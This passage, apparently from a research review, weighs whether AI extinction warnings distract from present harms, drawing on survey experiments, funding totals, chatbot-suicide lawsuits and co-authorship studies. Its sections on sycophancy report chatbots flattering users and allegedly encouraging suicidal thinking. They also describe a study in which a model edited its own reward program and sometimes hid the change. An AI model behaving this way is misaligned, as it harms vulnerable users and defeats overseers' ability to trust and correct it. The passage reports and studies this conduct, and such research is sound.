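| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

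Six of the seven effects are positive, although only the first is significant after adjustment. The one negative effect is on the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten. The adjusted P value only just misses the usual threshold, so this result deserves more attention than the label "not significant" suggests.

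Study 3, run partly to check that result, found a small rise instead. The two results differ by more than chance would easily produce. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap. A simple average of the two effects is a fall of about 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

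Study 3 is the best single piece of evidence because it was the largest and included all three questions. Its intervals make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale unlikely on any of the three. Extinction headlines may still distract people slightly, but the study would probably have detected a large effect.

The paper's title states that narratives about existential risk "do not distract", but its results section makes the weaker claim that there is no consistent evidence that they do. Hoes also qualifies the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

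Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people worry much more about immediate risks, but someone can think extinction is unlikely within ten years and still consider it the most important risk. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk similarly, which is odd if they were comparing severity, since human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring decision. They may have judged each risk by its own standard, in which case the ratings are weak evidence of their priorities.

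### Limits of a headline experiment

The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading five headlines, so they can't show how reading about extinction every week for three years would affect someone. Such a person might grow tired of the subject or come to see a wrongful arrest as trivial by comparison.

The rating questions also did not require participants to divide limited attention among risks, as the distraction argument assumes people must, because a participant could give every risk a ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and both tasks are closer to a real choice. However, their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

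Hoes and Gilardi also chose what each group would read. At a newspaper, an editor makes that choice and may drop a story about benefit fraud software to make room for one about human extinction. The harm described in the dropped story then gets less attention, even though readers who never saw the story can't have been distracted from it. Money can influence such choices. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is funding coverage of AI.

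Public opinion may not matter most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize people over AI risk, cites research showing that elites and institutions mainly determine policy on issues that get little public attention. If so, extinction warnings could affect what ministers do without changing voters' concerns.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* claims that talk of extinction served as a distraction in Europe. It describes a politician who repeated the extinction warning, praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This is consistent with the distraction hypothesis, but the politician may have wanted lighter regulation anyway and found the companies' promises convenient.

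*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, reads the evidence similarly. It takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

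At least one prominent critic has changed his mind about the distraction argument, for institutions as well as individuals. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, known for criticizing AI hype, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong about the argument, which he had dropped more than a year earlier. He thought the two communities had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were mostly unwilling to work together. This is an informed observer's impression, and it is somewhat more credible because he was giving up his own argument.

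### A small survey on question order

A participant in an introductory AI safety course had already run a much smaller test as their project. The survey asked 82 people, mainly students, about AI safety and bias in AI. Some answered the AI safety questions first, and others answered the bias questions first. If thinking about catastrophe distracts people from bias, those who started with AI safety should have cared less about bias.

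People who were asked about AI safety first considered bias just as important as other participants did and were as willing to fund research on it. They also gave more support to policies against bias, with a standardized effect of 0.23, which is usually considered small to moderate. Asking about bias first had no significant effect on attitudes to AI safety. People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28.

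The survey deserves little weight. With about 40 people in each group, it could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so finding no fall in concern is weak evidence that none occurred. The data are also consistent with a correlation anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. The project made six comparisons, testing three attitudes in two directions, and six independent tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. The rise in support for policy on bias may therefore be a fluke. It may also reflect a wish to seem consistent, since people who have just agreed that one AI problem needs regulation may feel awkward about rejecting the next.

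The correlation is a little more useful, because it suggests that the same people tend to worry about both kinds of harm. But it does not show that one worry causes the other, since both could come from a general distrust of technology.

### Grunewald's analysis of 2023

Erich Grunewald made the first systematic attempt to check the hypothesis against events at the end of 2023. He worked in AI governance and considered himself closer to AI safety than to AI ethics. He complained that people on both sides had made confident claims without looking for evidence, and he gathered five kinds of evidence himself.

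For policy, Grunewald relied mainly on Biden's executive order, which covered documented harms at length. He also listed bills in Congress on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. But he counted the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. He thought this evidence was weaker than the evidence from the executive order because an international summit has reason to choose problems that no country can solve alone.

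His most ambitious analysis used Google searches since January 2022. He estimated how interest in extinction from AI affected searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias and several well-known AI ethics researchers and organizations. He assumed that general interest in AI increases searches for both extinction and each topic, so he adjusted for it and treated any remaining association as the effect of interest in extinction.

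Most of the estimated effects could not be distinguished from zero, but four could. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organization, by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.02. Grunewald mentioned only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but his figures show that "AI ethics" is another.

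The model assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely. The pause letter, for example, warned about powerful AI and cited Bender's paper, so it could have increased searches for both without one causing the other. Grunewald admitted that the model was wrong and the evidence weak. Attention to a critic is also different from attention to the harms she studies. Many people may have looked Bender up because she disagreed with the letter, and then read nothing about discrimination.

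The same problem affects his evidence from Twitter, where AI ethics advocates gained followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. His figures on grants are more concrete. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which had received a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. But a foundation can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these may have been under consideration before the pause letter.

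Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism. People who defend talk of extinction sometimes say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or the loss of birds. He doubted the parallel because few environmentalists care about present damage but dismiss predictions about the climate, whereas many people take the equivalent position on AI. He also noted that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so it is not absurd to ask whether climate change has taken too much attention from it.

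He concluded that the five kinds of evidence together gave some reason to doubt the distraction hypothesis up to that point. This was a fair reading for 2023, but the evidence covers only a few months, so it supports few conclusions about later years. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the sums involved have since grown enormously.

### Money for each community

Public grant records and funders' own plans suggest that the main AI safety funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both figures are rough because some of the plans are guesses and money that passes from one funder to another may be counted twice. The figures agree with a March estimate by Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year and would soon direct more than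 $1 billion.

About $400 million of the 2025 total came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which argues that total funding for AI safety is still too low. Critics see the same money as a sign of undue influence. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. If the plans for 2026 hold, grants in that year alone will exceed that amount.

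Nobody seems to keep a comparable total for AI ethics. The largest relevant commitment comes from Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar. In October 2025 they promised $500 million over five years (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025), an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation, another member, lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Much of this is broader than AI ethics, and support for artists or schools may not reach researchers who study biased software. The foundations are also spending part of the money through their existing grant programs, so some of it might have gone to similar work anyway.

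Humanity AI's shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* puts the round at more than $18 million, which probably includes $10 million that Causeartist describes as set aside for a later open call. The AI Now Institute and DAIR each received $500,000. Another $3 million went to a civic education program led partly by the research institute Data & Society.

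The ratio of $1.8 billion to $100 million is 18 to 1, but both totals omit companies' spending on their own research, government spending and ordinary university budgets. Anthropic, for example, will continue its work on safety and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) inside the company, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Neither total includes a sociologist who studies welfare algorithms on a university salary, or a civil rights group that uses general donations to fund a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. AI safety probably has far more dedicated philanthropic money, but nobody knows how the two communities' full resources compare.

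Even a reliable ratio would not show that AI safety funding distracts from AI ethics, because the safety money may come from donors who would not otherwise have funded ethics. Coefficient Giving funds about a dozen causes, and many of its supporters in effective altruism also care about global health and animal welfare. If it spends more on AI safety, the increase may come out of malaria programs instead of fairness research. Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which were already interested in social justice, have increased their commitments since the extinction warnings began.

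Much larger sums may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, owns a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion.

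Most of this money has no settled purpose yet, and some may go to harms that AI ethics researchers study. Anthropic has said it may use its fund to address AI's effects on jobs, a problem to which it had already committed $200 million. Outsiders may struggle to track how the fund spends its money. Anthropic owns the fund as a company, so unlike a foundation it doesn't have to publish tax returns or spend a minimum share each year, as The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) explains. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities.

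AI safety funders also face practical limits on how fast they can spend. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that there are too few grantmakers and that much of the new money could take years to distribute. Some of it could also disappear if AI companies lose value. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked a handful of people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that the leading companies' value or revenue would fall by around 80% within two years, and one of them put the chance at 10% or more. If that happened, the AI safety community would lose funding because the companies it warns about had lost value, while AI ethics groups funded by older foundations might be less affected.

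### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

The evidence contradicts the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction quickly stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. The experiments had enough participants to detect a large effect of this kind, but none appeared consistently. The record also contradicts the prediction that funding for work on AI's social effects would disappear once extinction became a respectable concern, since ten foundations promised $500 million for this work more than two years after the pause letter.

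Nobody has properly tested the claim that critics such as Richards and colleagues care about most, that talk of extinction leads institutions with limited time and money to devote less of both to documented harms. Growth in funding doesn't refute this claim, because funding might have grown faster without such talk. Nor has anyone tested whether years of exposure to it change people's priorities, or whether fear of extinction changes what a law contains even when documented harms get their own chapter. Competition for space within a single institution could be especially severe, and surveys of the public can't detect it.

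An experiment could test the institutional version on people who make such decisions, including parliamentary staff, editors and grantmakers. Each would divide 100 hours of committee time, a page of news or a fixed budget among a list of AI problems and other subjects. Half would first read a briefing on extinction, and the other half an equally long briefing on AI in general. If the first group gave less to documented harms than the second, that would support the distraction hypothesis. Comparing the groups' allocations would also show whether the loss fell on AI ethics or on unrelated subjects such as climate change. Repeating the exercise six months later would show whether the effect lasts. However, people may divide an imaginary budget more generously than a real one.

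Evidence from real decisions would be harder to gather but more convincing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026 that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers debate the odds of human extinction. Because the panic was sudden, researchers could count news stories, hearings and bills about wrongful arrests, biased software and surveillance in the months before and after it, and record both their number and their share of all AI coverage. The attack on Hugging Face and the growing opposition to data centres would complicate the comparison, since they also changed what people said about AI that summer. Comparing countries or news outlets that covered the resignation heavily with others that barely mentioned it would only partly solve this problem, because outlets that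 give extinction a lot of space may differ in other ways too.

To test whether talk of extinction diverts funding, the best subjects are foundations that could plausibly fund either community. Researchers could track their grants for several years and check whether foundations that began to support AI safety then cut their support for AI ethics more than similar foundations that did not start funding safety. Grants to newsrooms would allow an even more reliable test if a funder had more qualified applicants than it could support and chose among them by lottery. Any later difference in how often the winners and losers wrote about documented harms would then very likely be an effect of the money.

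## Chatbots and suicide as a harm both communities study

The two communities have less reason to compete for attention when they study the same harm. One such harm may be suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The deaths are documented, so they concern AI ethics researchers. Families also allege that the chatbots encouraged users' self-destructive thoughts, which AI safety researchers would call a failure of alignment. The companies deny that their products caused the deaths, and neither of the two best-known lawsuits has produced a verdict.

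### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to companion chatbots, most of them designed by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it heavily before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) summarizes her claim that he died because of "extensive and deeply intimate interactions" with the chatbots.

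Garcia relied largely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. The company replied that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, the judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she let the product claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Her ruling was narrower than the title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests.

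In January 2026 all the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit, along with four similar cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. By October Harrison Dupré was describing it as settled. No jury heard the case, and the settlement leaves open whether the chatbot caused the death.

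Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million bid from Disney, and it blamed high development costs (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The company proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, with an auction on 1 December and a court hearing on 3 and 4 December, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale generally takes the assets without the seller's old liabilities, and people with claims against the seller have to seek payment from the proceeds, so a family that sued now might win and still collect little. State attorneys general have asked the court to protect minors and users' privacy before the company sells its data (Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*).

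### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided in it about suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from telling them about it.

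They also allege, Fortune reported, that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement above safety. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim in the complaint that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm.

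OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statements that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Metz quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

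Both sides can use the hundred referrals, which show that a safeguard was working but also that ChatGPT kept responding to signs of danger while the conversations continued. Raine's earlier illness does not settle the case, because California law can hold a defendant liable for conduct that was a substantial factor in a death, even if it was not the only cause. The transcripts will matter a great deal. OpenAI filed them under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI (2025).

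In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine's case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) summarizes a motion covering eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

More families have sued OpenAI since. In June, a Canadian mother filed a case over her daughter's death (The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026)). In October, the parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, sued too. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents them, says he had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI could not use one of its main arguments against the Raines in his case. The group expects the case to join the coordinated proceeding, where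 the Raine case is still pending.

### How training on approval rewards flattery

Lawyers for the families often call ChatGPT "sycophantic", a word they took from AI research. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It can arise from the ordinary way in which companies turn a text predictor into an assistant:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
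3. After many such choices, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will pick.
4. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that get a high score from the reward model.

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone asking for it. If people choose the agreeable answer slightly more often, the reward model gives agreement a slightly higher score, and the last step of training can turn this small difference into a strong tendency to agree.

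In the standard model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference between their scores. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and people choose the flattering one 55% of the time. Then *d* is about 0.2. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(*d*/β), where β measures how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that used to give each answer half the time would now give the flattering one 88% of the time, even though people chose it only 55% of the time.

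Real training is more complicated, but the first part of this account has good support. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants from several companies and found sycophancy in all of them. They also examined the human choices used in training and found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

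### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's account, published on 2 May, describes almost exactly the mechanism above. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' reaction.

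This is unusually direct evidence about a cause, because OpenAI changed its training, saw the behaviour get worse and removed the change. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update was released, so it is not evidence about his death. Withdrawing the update restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the families argue that the model was already dangerous. *California Cases to Watch in 2026* says they accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing a sycophantic, manipulative and addictive chatbot.

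### Studies of sycophancy and dependence

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

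The last result explains why the problem may not correct itself. Users who dislike bad advice will switch to another product, but these participants preferred the version that made them behave worse. The experiments assigned participants to versions at random, so they show cause and effect. However, they measured attitudes shortly after a conversation, and a quarrel with a friend is very different from a suicidal crisis.

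The most informative experiment on emotional dependence is a 2025 trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

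That last finding is a correlation. Fang and colleagues randomized the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Voice and topic had small, mixed effects. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but somewhat less dependent. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all is harmful.

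In January 2026 Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used software to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In the most common severe kind, Claude might confirm a false picture of reality. This kind appeared in roughly one in 1,300 conversations. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers could not see what users did afterwards, so they measured only the potential for harm.

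### Crisis among users and harm from chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how many of its roughly 800 million weekly users show signs of crisis in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
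| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These numbers would be large even if ChatGPT harmed nobody, though people sometimes treat them as a count of those it has harmed. About nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 would die each year, or some 1,400 a week, and many would probably have used the chatbot in their last days. A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, lower it or have no effect. Some people in crisis may have sought help because a chatbot told them to, and they have no reason to sue.

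Like face searches in large databases, the estimates can also include many false matches even when the error rate is low. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one harmless user in 1,000, those errors would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in the first row. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

A transcript can give better evidence about an individual. It may show that someone rejected an idea until the chatbot returned to it, or that they planned to tell a parent and the chatbot talked them out of it. Even then, a jury has to judge what the person would have done otherwise.

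OpenAI could investigate the wider question with data it already collects. Companies routinely give a new version of a chatbot to a random group of users before releasing it to everyone. If users given a more sycophantic version had more conversations with signs of crisis, or crises that lasted longer, than other users did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could start with the trial of its April 2025 update.

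### Incentives and training signals

People on the AI ethics side tend to start with the user and the company when they consider these deaths. Tech Justice Law argues that ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to create dependency, and that OpenAI sacrificed users' safety for profit. The important questions on this view are who was exposed to the product, who profited from it and who should pay for the damage.

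AI safety researchers start with the training signal. They regard a chatbot that flatters users to win approval as reward hacking, and as a small-scale version of later failures. People can usually spot flattery about a bad poem, but they may not notice when a far more capable system tells them what they want to hear about a scientific result or its own safety.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested one version of this worry in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, from political flattery to altering a checklist, and then gave it a new task in which it could edit the program that calculated its reward. It edited the program in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700, and in seven of those it tried to hide the change. A model without this training never edited the program in 100,000 attempts. Mild cheating can therefore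 generalize to something worse, but the behavior was rare and the training had also rewarded cheating more serious than flattery, so the result doesn't show that a sycophantic chatbot will go on to deceive its makers.

If the pursuit of engagement is the main cause of flattery, a nonprofit's chatbot should flatter much less than a company's, but if the cause is training on human approval, it would flatter too. The 2023 finding that assistants from several companies were sycophantic somewhat favours the training explanation, though all of those companies wanted customers, so engagement could also have played a part. The GPT-4o update fits both explanations. The thumbs-up reward was a flawed signal, and OpenAI released the update partly because users liked it.

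### Remedies and companion chatbot laws

Testing before release is the easiest remedy to agree on. Measuring how often a model endorses delusions would protect vulnerable users and let alignment researchers check whether training had gone wrong. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release checks and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Incident reporting also appeals to both communities, because they now learn about failures largely from lawsuits and what companies choose to disclose.

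Two American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by the end of 2025. New York's, which took effect that November, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. People injured by a violation of that law can sue for at least $1,000.

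Neither law requires companies to test chatbots for sycophancy before release. The hundred referrals in Raine's case also show that a count of referrals is a weak measure of safety. A company could report a high number because its safeguards work well or because its chatbot keeps distressed people talking.

Companies have introduced their own age protections. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI added parental controls and alerts after the Raines sued. These measures have wide support, but three of the five people whose deaths are described in the motion on the ChatGPT cases were adults. Checking ages and scanning conversations for signs of crisis also requires collecting very sensitive information, which troubles AI ethics researchers who work on privacy. Teenagers who expect an alert to go to a parent may also stop telling anyone about suicidal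 thoughts.

The two communities' remedies differ most where a technical fix would leave the business unchanged. An alignment researcher might be satisfied with a companion chatbot that no longer flatters or misleads. Many in AI ethics would still ask whether a company should sell simulated friendship to children, and would want compensation for affected families whether or not the next model is fixed. Conversely, a large damages award could lead a company to add warnings or exclude teenagers while it continued to train its models on users' approval.

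### How much the communities work together

The strongest sign of common ground comes from the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026, after a similar one by Florida in June. The states accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. Their complaints cite suicide, delusions, children's data and manipulative flattery, as well as the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, has also joined Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit over loss of control (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

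But attorneys general and plaintiffs' lawyers belong to neither research community. They combine the two kinds of harm because a longer list of failures makes a stronger case against the same defendant, and they don't have to decide which kind matters more.

Shared research is harder to find. One example, *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025) by Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues, uses the vocabulary of alignment to discuss emotional dependence. It describes "social reward hacking", in which a system exploits a user's emotional needs to get approval or engagement. Another is a 2025 study of chatbots as therapists by Jared Moore and colleagues, presented at the AI ethics conference FAccT. They found that models encouraged delusional thinking, a harm to psychiatric patients, and they suggested that the likely reason was sycophancy, an idea from AI safety.

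A few papers of this kind show that concepts pass between the two communities, but not that the communities regularly collaborate. Most of the studies described here came from one community or from researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction. A joint study would have clear advantages. Safety teams inside companies have the conversation logs and can change how a model is trained, and researchers who interview users and families can find out what happened after the conversation ended.

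## What thousands of papers show about separation and shared categories

Two much larger studies give a better idea of how often the two communities work together than a few papers on chatbots can. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how papers in each field treat the other field, and which risks and remedies both discuss. Both studies found a wide separation, but software did much of the sorting, and the size of the gap depends on how it sorted.

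### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences covered machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialized in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those mainly about other topics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection. Among the remaining 4,564 researchers, they linked any two who had written a paper together.

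The main measure is homophily, the share of links that stay within one group. Suppose a network has ten links. Four join two safety researchers, four join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links stay within a group, so homophily is 80%.

In the real network, homophily was 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller also calculated it for each field separately, counting only links with at least one member of that field. In the ten-link example, four of the six links involving a safety researcher stay within safety, or 67%. The real figures were 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These three percentages imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about 49 links would have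 crossed.

Cross-field links also depend on relatively few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 researchers with the most co-authors, homophily rose to 90.7%. They then looked at the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% on 88.1%. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.)

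To see whether this was unusual, they compared the network with two kinds of randomised network. One kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The other kept each person's number of links but changed whom the links led to.

| Share of cross-field chains passing through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
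| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The comparison with shuffled labels is more revealing. Two groups drawn at random from the same network would depend on the top 1% of authors for 52.9% of the connections between them, only about five percentage points less than the two real fields do. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the concentration arises because a few people in AI research co-write papers with a great many others. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile because the top 1%'s share fell to zero once they removed 100 authors. It fell to zero in both randomised networks too, so this result has little to do with the divide. The rise in homophily is better evidence that a small number of people hold the two fields together.

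Their results on distance are similarly mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But the figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, slightly lower than for safety–ethics pairs. Some of the apparent distance between the fields may be due to ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups.

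### Problems with the labels

A paper counted as pure safety if all the keywords it matched came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. Some keywords are very general, such as "testing", "validation" and "explainability" on the safety list, so a paper on racial bias that mentions validation could count as mixed. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but also many irrelevant ones. The language model was good at removing these, but the remaining papers kept their keyword-based labels.

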